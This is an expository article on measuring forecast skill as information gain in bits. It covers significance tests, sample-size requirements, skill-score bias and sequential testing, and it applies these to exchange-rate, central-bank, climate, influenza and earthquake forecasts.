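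A Student's t curve reduces the excess gain from earlier years because its heavier tails allow for an uncertain spread. The analyst can also leave out the year being scored and build the climatology from all the others. This works less well if neighbouring years resemble each other, because they then contain information about the missing year. For yes/no events, the analyst can add an imaginary year split equally between yes and no, as Roulston and Smith did with their ensemble runs. An event that never happened in ten years then gets a probability of 0.5/11, or 4.5 per cent.

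### The standard error of a mean gain

The mean gain is an average of N differences, one for each forecast. If the differences are independent and have a standard deviation of s, then

standard error = s / √N

The mean difference between the two forecasts' scores, divided by its standard error, is the Diebold–Mariano statistic, which the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed in 1995. If the two forecasts are equally good, the statistic lies between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95 per cent of the time in large samples. The test works with almost any score. It compares the two forecasts on each occasion, which removes much of the variation caused by some occasions being harder to forecast than others.

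Forecasts more than one step ahead overlap, so their gains are rarely independent. An oil shock in July affects four-quarter forecasts made in January and in April. Diebold and Mariano therefore replace s² with

γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γₕ₋₁)

where h is the horizon and γⱼ is the covariance between gains j periods apart. The sum stops at h − 1 because forecasts made h periods apart don't cover any of the same surprises. If gains one, two and three quarters apart have correlations of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, the variance is 1 + 2 × 1.5 = 4 times as large. The standard error doubles, and 80 quarterly forecasts are worth only 20 independent ones.

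In a short sample, the estimated long-run variance of the gains can be negative, and the test statistic then can't be calculated. For example, gains of 1, −1, 1 and −1 have γ₀ = 1 and γ₁ = −0.75, so for h = 2 the estimated variance is γ₀ + 2γ₁ = −0.5. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, find that negative estimates are frequent at sample sizes common in practice. Even a positive estimate can be much too small, and the test can then indicate a difference that doesn't exist.

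*The Accuracy of the Survey of Professional Forecasters for the Euro Area* (Profumo, 2018) evaluates 35 quarterly rounds of a European Central Bank survey that forecasts inflation, unemployment and growth up to five years ahead. Those 35 quarters contain at most two five-year periods that don't overlap. Profumo used newer versions of the test, which require a larger statistic to allow for uncertainty in the variance estimate. The survey didn't generally beat a random walk or two kinds of autoregression, and in some cases the baselines seemed better. With so few independent periods, failure to find a difference is weak evidence that the forecasts are equally good.

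Gains from different places are also correlated. If the gains of 50 states have a pairwise correlation of 0.2 in the same week, their average is only as precise as that of about five independent states. An analyst can allow for this by averaging over the states and then treating each week as one observation.

The Diebold–Mariano test is also an imperfect way to choose between models. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (2015), Diebold's retrospective on the test, argues that holding back data for forecasts isn't especially good protection against overfitting when comparing models, though it does show which forecasts did better in the past. In a forum post about *DMARIANO*, Estima's software procedure for the test, Clark writes that the plain test is biased towards the smaller of two nested models at short horizons, so if it favours the larger one anyway, the larger one probably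 does forecast better.

### How many forecasts are enough?

An event has a true probability of 60 per cent. The forecaster knows this, and the baseline says 50 per cent. As in the rain example, the forecast gains 0.263 bits when the event happens and loses 0.322 bits when it doesn't. The expected gain is

0.6 × 0.263 − 0.4 × 0.322 = 0.029 bits

and the standard deviation is

(0.263 + 0.322) × √(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.287 bits

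A single gain therefore varies about ten times as much as the average the analyst is trying to measure. For the expected gain to be twice its standard error, N must be

(2 × 0.287 / 0.029)² ≈ 390

The table repeats the calculation for other probabilities, always with a correct forecast and a baseline of 50 per cent.

| True probability | Expected gain (bits) | Standard deviation (bits) | Events needed |
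|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.007 | 0.14 | 1,590 |
| 60% | 0.029 | 0.29 | 390 |
| 70% | 0.119 | 0.56 | 90 |

For small gains, the number of events needed is roughly 11.5 divided by the gain in bits, so a gain a quarter as large requires four times as many events. The relationship holds because the variance of the gain shrinks in proportion to the gain when the forecast is correct and close to the baseline.

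With 390 events, the measured gain has only an even chance of exceeding two standard errors, because half of all samples fall below the expected value. Raising the chance to 80 per cent takes about 785 events. Someone who forecasts one election a year will never collect that many, so a real skill of this size can't be detected from their record. A daily forecaster could collect them in just over two years if the days were independent.

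### One surprising outcome

The standard error can be misleading when a forecaster is very confident. For example, a forecaster might say 99.9 per cent on 20 occasions when the baseline says 50 per cent and the true probability is 90 per cent. The forecast gains about 1 bit each time the event happens and loses about 9 bits each time it doesn't. The expected gain is almost zero, but the measured gain depends heavily on the number of misses.

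| Misses in 20 | Chance of this result | Mean gain (bits) | Standard error (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 29% | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 19% | −0.50 | 0.82 |

A forecaster with no misses seems to have a gain of one bit with a standard error of zero. The standard error is zero because it is calculated only from outcomes in the sample, and the misses that would cause large losses haven't happened yet. One miss halves the mean gain. Reporting the largest single loss, along with the mean recalculated without it, shows readers how much the mean depends on one outcome. The recalculated mean shouldn't replace the original, because the large losses are a real consequence of the forecaster's overconfidence.

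Continuous outcomes can make the problem worse. If two normal forecasts have different spreads, the gain includes a multiple of the squared error. Squaring magnifies extreme errors, so the gain can have infinite variance even when the errors have finite variance. Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen (2026) show in *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* that the Diebold–Mariano statistic then doesn't approach a normal distribution, however large the sample. In their simulations, a test at the 5 per cent level rejected a true hypothesis of equal accuracy up to 70 per cent of the time.

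They recommend subsampling, which recalculates the statistic on many shorter stretches of the series and uses the spread of the results to set the threshold. In their example of risk forecasts for emerging-market exchange rates, the standard test favoured one elaborate volatility model over all nine competitors. With subsampling, they could no longer reject that simple forecasts from a moving window of past data were just as good.

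### The bias of the skill score

A small sample makes a mean gain imprecise without biasing it, but it biases the skill score against the forecast. Wheatcroft shows this with two equally good point forecasts whose errors are independent and normal, with a variance of 1. If F and B are the mean squared errors of the forecast and the baseline over N occasions, the skill score is 1 − F/B, and its true value is zero.

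F averages 1, but 1/B averages more than 1, because a sample in which B happens to be small raises 1/B by more than an equally unusual large B lowers it. For normal errors the average of 1/B is N/(N − 2). Since F and B are independent, the average skill score is

1 − N/(N − 2) = −2/(N − 2)

With ten forecasts, a method exactly as good as the baseline appears 25 per cent worse on average, which is a skill of −0.25. Its average skill is −0.04 with 50 forecasts and −0.02 with 100. If the two are swapped, the baseline appears 25 per cent worse than the method on average with ten forecasts.

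The logarithm of the ratio has no such bias. F and B have the same distribution, so log F and log B have the same average, and

average of log(F/B) = average of log F − average of log B = 0

The gain that one gets by converting the ratio into bits, ½ log₂(B/F), therefore also averages zero.

Real forecasts of the same outcomes usually have similar errors, which reduces the bias. If the correlation between the errors is r, the average skill score is −2(1 − r²)/(N − 2). With ten forecasts, the average is −0.09 when the correlation is 0.8, compared with −0.25 when the errors are uncorrelated.

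Wheatcroft also simulated probability forecasts. Two forecasters each issued a random probability between 0 and 1, and a coin toss decided which was the true probability of the event, so the forecasters were equally good on average. For both the log score and the Brier score, the skill score was biased in small samples, while the plain difference between their scores showed no apparent bias. An analyst who tests skill scores for significance would too often conclude that the baseline is better. Wheatcroft suggests bootstrapping the differences instead, by drawing many new samples from them with replacement and seeing how much the mean varies.

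### Testing as outcomes arrive

The tests so far assume that the analyst fixes N in advance. In practice, people look at the scores every month and stop when the result seems clear. Each look adds to the overall chance of a false alarm. With a 5 per cent test, five evenly spaced looks raise that chance to about 14 per cent, and ten to about 19 per cent.

Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, avoid this problem with e-values. An e-value is a number that can't be negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, like the payout from a one-dollar bet against the hypothesis at fair odds. If the hypothesis is true, a gambler who keeps reinvesting the payout has at most a 5 per cent chance of *ever* reaching 20 dollars. The analyst can therefore check the total after every outcome and reject the hypothesis as soon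 as it reaches 20.

Log scores produce such a bet directly. If the baseline's probabilities are true, the ratio of the forecast's probability to the baseline's averages 1. As in the bookmaker example, the product of these ratios is the gambler's money, and the base-2 logarithm of that product is the total gain in bits. Once the total gain reaches log₂ 20 = 4.3 bits, one can reject the hypothesis that the baseline's probabilities are true. A forecaster who correctly says 60 per cent against a baseline of 50 per cent reaches that total after about 150 events on average.

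That is far fewer than 390, but the conclusion is also weaker, because the baseline can be wrong without the forecast being any better. If the true probability were 55 per cent, forecasts of 50 and 60 per cent would have practically the same expected log score. The gambler's money would rise and fall with almost no trend, and could easily reach 20 dollars at some point.

Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, test the average difference in scores directly. They calculate a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one for each time, with a 95 per cent chance that they all contain the true average difference. They don't assume that the forecasters' relative skill stays constant or that outcomes follow any particular distribution. An ordinary confidence interval is narrower, but in their simulations the chance that it had missed the true value at least once kept growing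 as more outcomes arrived.

For the forecaster who says 60 per cent, the simplest of their formulas needs about 930 events before the expected gain exceeds the interval's half-width, even when the formula is tuned for that sample size. Being able to check the result at any time therefore requires more than twice as many events as a single test with N fixed in advance. Their preferred version adapts to the observed variance and often gives a much narrower interval, but it can't help much here because the gains vary about as much as their range allows.

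Choe and Ramdas's main method also requires score differences to be bounded, and differences in log scores aren't. One fix is to raise very small probabilities to a minimum value, but the score is then no longer proper. For yes/no events, Choe and Ramdas can also divide each difference by what the forecast would have gained if the outcome had favoured it. This keeps the log score's proper incentives, but the result is no longer in bits, and the method gives only an upper limit on the forecast's relative skill.

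A confidence sequence for 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019 showed that probabilities from betting odds had a better average Brier score than those from the website FiveThirtyEight, by between 0.0006 and 0.0027. The odds beat a baseline built from each team's past wins and losses by between 0.006 and 0.010. Even the smaller difference was clear by the end, but only because there were so many games.

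The choice of null hypothesis matters in these tests as well. Alexander Henzi and Johanna Ziegel had earlier developed a sequential test of the null hypothesis that one forecaster is never better than another. Choe and Ramdas point out that this test would eventually reject the null for a forecaster who is slightly better on Sundays and much worse on every other day, even though that forecaster is worse on average. In rainfall forecasts for Frankfurt, they found strong evidence that one method was better than another at some time between 2012 and 2017, but not that it was better on average over the period.

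Forecasts several steps ahead need stronger evidence because they overlap. For twelve-month forecasts, Grob and colleagues describe a test that splits the outcomes into twelve interleaved series, bets on each separately, and averages the highest amounts reached. The average must reach about 135 dollars instead of 20.

Grob and colleagues used e-values to test the calibration of monthly inflation forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland, rather than their gains over a baseline. Two simple baselines, a no-change forecast with a normal distribution and a univariate autoregression, were generally well calibrated. Larger Bayesian models, which forecast many variables together, were overconfident, especially during the financial crisis in the United States and the post-pandemic rise in euro-area inflation. Tests on the whole sample often missed such episodes because periods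 when forecasts are too low can offset periods when they are too high.

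## How large are the gains that forecasters achieve?

Measured gains range from slightly below zero for exchange rates to about 2 bits for sea temperatures in the tropical Pacific. Much of this range comes from different baselines, because economists usually compare exchange-rate forecasts with a random walk, while climate researchers usually compare theirs with climatology.

Few researchers publish their results in bits. An "implied gain" is a ratio of typical errors converted into bits. The conversion assumes that errors are normally distributed and that the forecasts' spreads are correct.

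### Exchange rates

By the end of the 1970s, economists had models that fitted past exchange rates reasonably well. In *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, Meese and Rogoff (1983) tested whether such models could also forecast. They used the dollar's rates against the German mark, the Japanese yen and the British pound, and a trade-weighted average of its rates against a larger group of currencies. Their three economic models explained exchange rates by differences between countries in money supply, income and interest rates. Two of the models also included expected inflation, and one of those two included trade balances.

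The data began in March 1973, when the major currencies started to float. Meese and Rogoff made their first forecasts in November 1976 and re-estimated every model each month until June 1981. They forecast one, three, six and twelve months ahead. The models' exchange rate forecasts depend on future money supplies, incomes and interest rates, so Meese and Rogoff supplied the actual values, which real forecasters don't have. Even so, in the main comparison the models failed to beat the random walk at any horizon. The forward rate, at which traders agree today to exchange currencies later, beat the random walk only for the mark at twelve months.

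One suspected cause was that the link between money, income and interest rates had broken down in many countries, especially the United States. Meese and Rogoff therefore tried replacing money supplies with price levels. The simplest model then depends only on the two countries' relative prices, an idea called purchasing power parity (PPP). The table compares this model's root mean squared errors, which are roughly percentages, with those of the random walk.

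| Dollar against | Months ahead | Random walk's error (%) | PPP model's error (%) | Implied gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 1 | 3.17 | 3.31 | −0.06 |
| Mark | 12 | 12.98 | 15.25 | −0.23 |
| Yen | 1 | 3.70 | 3.70 | 0.00 |
| Yen | 12 | 18.31 | 21.80 | −0.25 |
| Pound | 1 | 2.56 | 2.57 | −0.01 |
| Pound | 12 | 9.96 | 12.51 | −0.33 |
| Trade-weighted average | 1 | 1.99 | 2.18 | −0.13 |
| Trade-weighted average | 12 | 8.65 | 10.48 | −0.28 |

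Meese and Rogoff published 36 comparisons of this kind, covering three models, four exchange rates and three horizons. The random walk was more accurate in 35 and tied in one. Its forecasts were still poor, since its typical error for the yen was 18 per cent, which would make the forecast useless to most importers. The twelve-month results rest on very little evidence, because the forecasts covered less than five years.

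A few variants did better. The model with trade balances beat the random walk for the trade-weighted dollar at six and twelve months when it used the past year's inflation as the measure of expected inflation. But Meese and Rogoff tried a great many variants, and some would have beaten the random walk by luck. Some combinations of two forecasts also beat it one month ahead, but none did so for more than one exchange rate.

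In *Exchange rate predictability*, Jackson and Magkonis (2024) collected 8,413 error ratios from four decades of studies that compared exchange rate models with a random walk. The average ratio was 1.04, which implies a loss of 0.06 bits, but an ordinary average of ratios exaggerates the losses. The ratios had a standard deviation of 0.23. If their logarithms roughly follow a normal curve, the average implied loss is only about 0.02 bits, and the models had smaller errors than the random walk in nearly half of the comparisons.

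Jackson and Magkonis also found that PPP models had ratios about 7 per cent lower than those of comparable models based on money supplies, an advantage of 0.10 bits. Nonlinear models had ratios about 5 per cent higher than linear ones. Ratios fell by roughly 2 per cent for each extra year of horizon. They did not depend on the forecast period, so there is little sign that decades of new methods have improved exchange-rate forecasts relative to a random walk.

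In an earlier survey of the same literature, the economist Barbara Rossi likewise found more predictability when models were linear and had few estimated parameters. The toughest baseline was the random walk without drift, which predicts no change. But Rossi also found more predictability with Taylor rules, which describe how central banks set interest rates, whereas Jackson and Magkonis found no clear effect. They also disagree about the forecast horizon. According to VoxEU's *Are exchange rates predictable*, a summary of Rossi's findings, no horizon is systematically the most predictable across models. Any gains in this field are small enough for the choice of studies to affect the conclusion.

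### Federal Reserve forecasts

The Federal Reserve's staff clearly beat simple baselines, but only for the very near future. Before each meeting of the committee that sets American interest rates, the staff prepared forecasts known as the Greenbook. For meetings from 1997 to 2008, these forecasts were significantly more accurate than a random walk, an AR(1) and an average of several univariate models at horizons of less than one quarter. By one year ahead, at least one of the three baselines usually did as well. The comparison used typical errors and how often the forecasts got the direction of change wrong, so it doesn't directly measure the gain in bits.

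The early advantage probably comes from fresher data. When the staff forecast the current quarter's growth, they may already have a month or two of figures on jobs, sales and production, while a quarterly autoregression uses data only up to the previous quarter. These monthly figures are new information in the sense of conditional mutual information, but they are less useful for predicting next year's growth.

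The Greenbook's inflation forecasts were no better than the naive rule of Atkeson and Ohanian a year ahead, which fits this pattern.

### Sea temperatures and seasonal outlooks

Climate researchers have measured some of the largest gains in the tropical Pacific, where El Niño warms the sea surface every few years. *Probabilistic skill in ensemble seasonal forecasts* (Smith, Du and colleagues, 2014) evaluated five European climate models from the ENSEMBLES project. The project ran each model nine times from slightly different starting conditions in February, May, August and November of every year from 1960 to 2005, which gives 46 forecasts for each starting month. The forecasts were retrospective, made long after most of the outcomes.

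Smith and colleagues turned each set of nine runs into a smooth probability curve and mixed it with climatology, giving climatology more weight where the model was less reliable. This limits how badly a poor model can score. In an older project, one model's November forecasts were pure climatology from the fourth month onward because the model received no weight.

The table shows the two best models' gains over climatology for November forecasts of Pacific temperatures. Smith and colleagues report gains as negative numbers, so the signs here are reversed.

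| Months ahead | ECMWF model's gain (bits) | UK Met Office model's gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.15 | 1.90 |
| 2 | 2.03 | 1.92 |
| 4 | 1.36 | 1.29 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| 7 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| 14 | 0.39 | 0.31 |

A gain of 2.15 bits means that the ECMWF model typically gave the actual temperature more than four times the density that climatology gave it. At seven months the factor was 1.4. The small gains after that are less certain, because Smith and colleagues chose the width of the curves and the weight on climatology partly using the years they were scoring. When they used a stricter method that kept each year's outcome out of these choices, significant skill lasted only four months. That method has less data for its estimates, so it may understate the skill.

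Persistence was a much stronger baseline. Smith and colleagues took the temperature from the month before each forecast began and put a probability curve around it, with a width that depended on the horizon. Most models added little or nothing to this forecast when they started in August or November, and persistence beat two of them during the first three months. When they started in February, most models beat persistence at every horizon. El Niño events usually fade in the northern spring, so February's conditions are a poor guide to May's, and a model of the ocean can add more.

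In the part of the Atlantic where many hurricanes form, the gains over climatology were smaller, and the models and persistence had similar skill. Under the stricter method, the models' November forecasts there had significant skill for only two months.

Researchers can also use bits to compare different ways of improving a forecast. A model from Kiel, Germany, gained up to 1 bit at short horizons over its predecessor from about four years earlier. By contrast, cutting the ECMWF model from nine runs to two reduced the density it gave to the outcome by about 7 per cent at six months, a loss of 0.10 bits. Cutting it to four runs lost only 0.04 bits. Adding runs beyond nine would presumably help too, but each extra run would help less.

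Seasonal forecasts for land are much less informative. The US Climate Prediction Center issues outlooks for temperature and precipitation over the coming three months. From 1995 to the early 2010s, their average gain over climatology was about 2 per cent of the maximum possible for temperature and 0.5 per cent for precipitation, with no improvement over time. The outlooks use three categories that are equally likely under climatology, so a perfect forecast would gain log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. The average gains were therefore about 0.03 bits for temperature and 0.01 bits for precipitation. The temperature gain is like raising the probability assigned to the category that occurred from 33.3 to 34.1 per cent.

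Some of the missing information was in the temperature record. The Center took its climatology from a recent 30-year period, which lags behind a warming climate. Combining the outlooks with an extrapolation of past trends, which needed no model of the atmosphere, more than doubled their average gain over climatology. The probabilities also needed adjustment, because the temperature outlooks were too cautious and the precipitation outlooks too confident.

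### Influenza admissions

American influenza forecasters have to predict weekly hospital admissions in each state, Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico up to four weeks ahead. The baseline is a random walk. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports that 6 of 23 models beat this baseline in the first season and 12 of 18 in the second, but these counts include the official ensemble, and the totals also include the baseline itself. Without these two, the counts are 5 of 21 and 11 of 16.

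The table gives weighted interval scores relative to the baseline, so a value below 1 means the forecasts scored better than the baseline. Coverage is how often the outcome fell inside the 95 per cent prediction interval.

| | 2021–22 | 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|
| Best model's relative score | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Ensemble's relative score | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Worst model's relative score | 1.97 | 1.88 |
| Ensemble's coverage, 1 and 4 weeks ahead | 89% and 83% | 86% and 78% |
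| Baseline's coverage, 1 and 4 weeks ahead | 82% and 82% | 79% and 70% |

The ensemble's score relative to the baseline improved slightly in the second season, even though its average penalty rose from 14 to 52. The penalty rose because far more people went to hospital that season, with admissions peaking at 26,600 a week. The baseline's penalty roughly quadrupled, from 17 to 68.

Some of the ensemble's advantage came from the baseline's overconfidence. In 2022–23, the baseline's 95 per cent intervals missed 30 per cent of outcomes four weeks ahead, and a baseline with wider intervals would probably have been harder to beat. The ensemble was overconfident too, particularly when admissions were changing quickly. In its worst week, its four-week intervals contained the outcomes for only 15 per cent of the states and territories. Converting the relative scores into bits would be misleading because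 both forecasts' spreads were so far from correct.

The ensemble did at least as well as the baseline in all 52 places in 2022–23 and in 47 of them the year before, more than any individual model. This consistency may be more useful than the best average score to a health department that has to choose a forecast before the season starts, because the best model changed from one season to the next.

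Measuring errors on a logarithmic scale can change whether a model beats the baseline. A Johns Hopkins University model had the worst relative score of 2022–23 on the ordinary scale, 1.88, but it beat the baseline on logarithms of the counts, scoring 0.82. Errors of hundreds of admissions in large states dominate the ordinary score, while logarithms give more weight to proportional errors, including those in small states.

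CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* used the logarithmic scale for its main results. The baseline beat only nine of the 28 contributed models that season, and the ensemble beat all but one. The change of scale accounts for part of the apparent further progress since 2021–22, when seven of the 21 contributed models beat the baseline on the logarithmic scale and five did without it. The weeks forecast also changed slightly, to the current week and the next three.

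In *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*, Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026) compared ten seasons between 2014–15 and 2024–25. Until 2020, forecasters predicted the share of doctors' visits with influenza-like symptoms. The main score was the exponential of the average log score, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities that a forecaster gave to the actual outcomes. The information gain would be the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of this score to a baseline's score. Later seasons used interval scores for hospital admissions, so the scores don't give a single series of gains for the decade.

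The official ensemble was among the best forecasts in every season, and no type of model was consistently best. Statistical models generally did better than mechanistic and machine-learning models in the earlier seasons, but not in the later ones. Hines and colleagues also found that teams that had participated for more years tended to forecast more accurately, although the association was statistically significant in only four seasons. Experience may have helped, but teams that did badly may also have been more likely to drop out.

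### How gains change with the horizon

The gain over climatology usually shrinks as the horizon lengthens, as it did in the Pacific, but the gain over a random walk can grow. For an AR(1) series, the best univariate forecast h steps ahead gains ½ log₂ [2 / (1 + φ^h)] bits over a random walk, and this gain rises towards half a bit as h increases.

Suppose a price-adjusted exchange rate returns to its long-run level with a monthly φ of 0.98, so that half of any deviation disappears in just under three years. The table shows the expected gains of a forecaster who knows φ and the long-run level.

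| Months ahead | Gain over climatology (bits) | Gain over the random walk (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 | 0.01 |
| 12 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| 36 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| 120 | 0.01 | 0.44 |

Ten years ahead, this forecaster knows almost nothing beyond the long-run distribution but has by far the largest lead over the random walk. The lead grows with the horizon because the random walk always forecasts that today's deviation will last. This could explain why Jackson and Magkonis found better ratios at longer horizons and with PPP models, which also assume that deviations fade slowly.

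The table also shows why researchers would struggle to find any gain one month ahead. The exact figure in the first row is 0.007 bits, and an expected gain that small would need about 1,600 monthly forecasts, or more than 130 years of data, to equal twice its standard error. Meese and Rogoff had less than five years of forecasts, and they had to estimate their PPP model's coefficients from a few years of earlier data. The model's losses grew with the horizon, the opposite of what the table shows for a forecaster who knows the coefficients.

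The Greenbook's advantage faded at longer horizons because it depended on recent data, which soon lost their value. A graph of gains over at least two baselines, plotted by horizon, can therefore help to identify where a forecaster's advantage comes from. If the gain over the random walk rises with the horizon while the gain over climatology falls towards zero, the random walk is forecasting poorly. If both gains fall, the forecaster has less useful information at longer horizons.

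### Comparing gains across fields

The Pacific and exchange-rate forecasts look much more alike when they are measured against the same baseline. The Pacific gains of about 2 bits are over climatology, while the exchange-rate gains of roughly zero are over a no-change forecast. In the exchange-rate example, a no-change forecast one month ahead would itself gain 2.3 bits over climatology. Most of the November forecasts for the Pacific gained little or nothing over persistence.

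A fair comparison between fields also needs similar kinds of outcome. The seasonal outlooks for the United States have only three categories, so no forecast could gain more than 1.58 bits over climatology. The density forecasts for the Pacific have no such limit and averaged more than 1.58 bits. Dividing temperature into three categories would lose some of the information in those forecasts and reduce their gains.

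Earthquake forecasts show that the unit of counting matters as well. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, an international project that tests forecasts against later earthquakes, uses the gain per earthquake. Each forecast gives an expected number of earthquakes for every cell of a map. If F and B are the forecast's and the baseline's expected numbers, and N earthquakes occur, then

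gain per earthquake = average of ln(F / B) where earthquakes occurred − (total F − total B) / N

in nats. The last term penalises a forecaster who simply predicts more earthquakes everywhere. Suppose ten earthquakes occur, all in cells where the forecast was three times the baseline, and the totals were 12 and 10. The gain is ln 3 − 0.2 = 0.90 nats, or 1.30 bits, per earthquake. If the map has 1,000 cells, the same forecast gains only 0.013 bits per cell. Nobody should compare the first figure with a gain per day of weather forecasts.

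The gain also depends on the baseline in earthquake forecasting. A forecaster can gain a lot over a constant rate for the whole region just by marking the known faults. ETAS, the standard clustering model, is a more demanding baseline because it predicts aftershocks from the record of past earthquakes. A neural network that uses the same record and no other data can beat ETAS only by modelling that record better.

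The forecasting platform Metaculus publishes two scores based on logarithms. For a yes/no question, its baseline score is

100 × (1 + log₂ p)

where p is the probability given to what happened. This is 100 times the gain in bits over a forecast of 50 per cent. Someone who says 1 per cent for an event that almost never happens will usually earn 99 points, so a high average can simply mean that the questions were easy. The peer score replaces the 50 per cent with the other forecasters' probabilities and uses natural logarithms, so 100 points are 1.44 bits. It allows for easy questions, but it measures a lead over other people and not over a naive rule.

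Benchmarks for general-purpose time-series models, which are trained on many series and then applied to new ones, have a similar problem. Two of the main benchmarks, fev-bench and GIFT-Eval, compare these models with a seasonal naive forecast. On pure noise, that forecast is half a bit worse than forecasting the series' mean, just as the random walk is. A model that always forecasts the mean would therefore cut the typical error by 29 per cent without predicting any of the variation. As a result, the same model can look better on a benchmark with many noisy series than on one with strongly seasonal series. A benchmark's percentages are useful for ranking models on the same series, but they can't be compared with another benchmark's unless both also report a stronger baseline, such as an autoregression fitted to each series.
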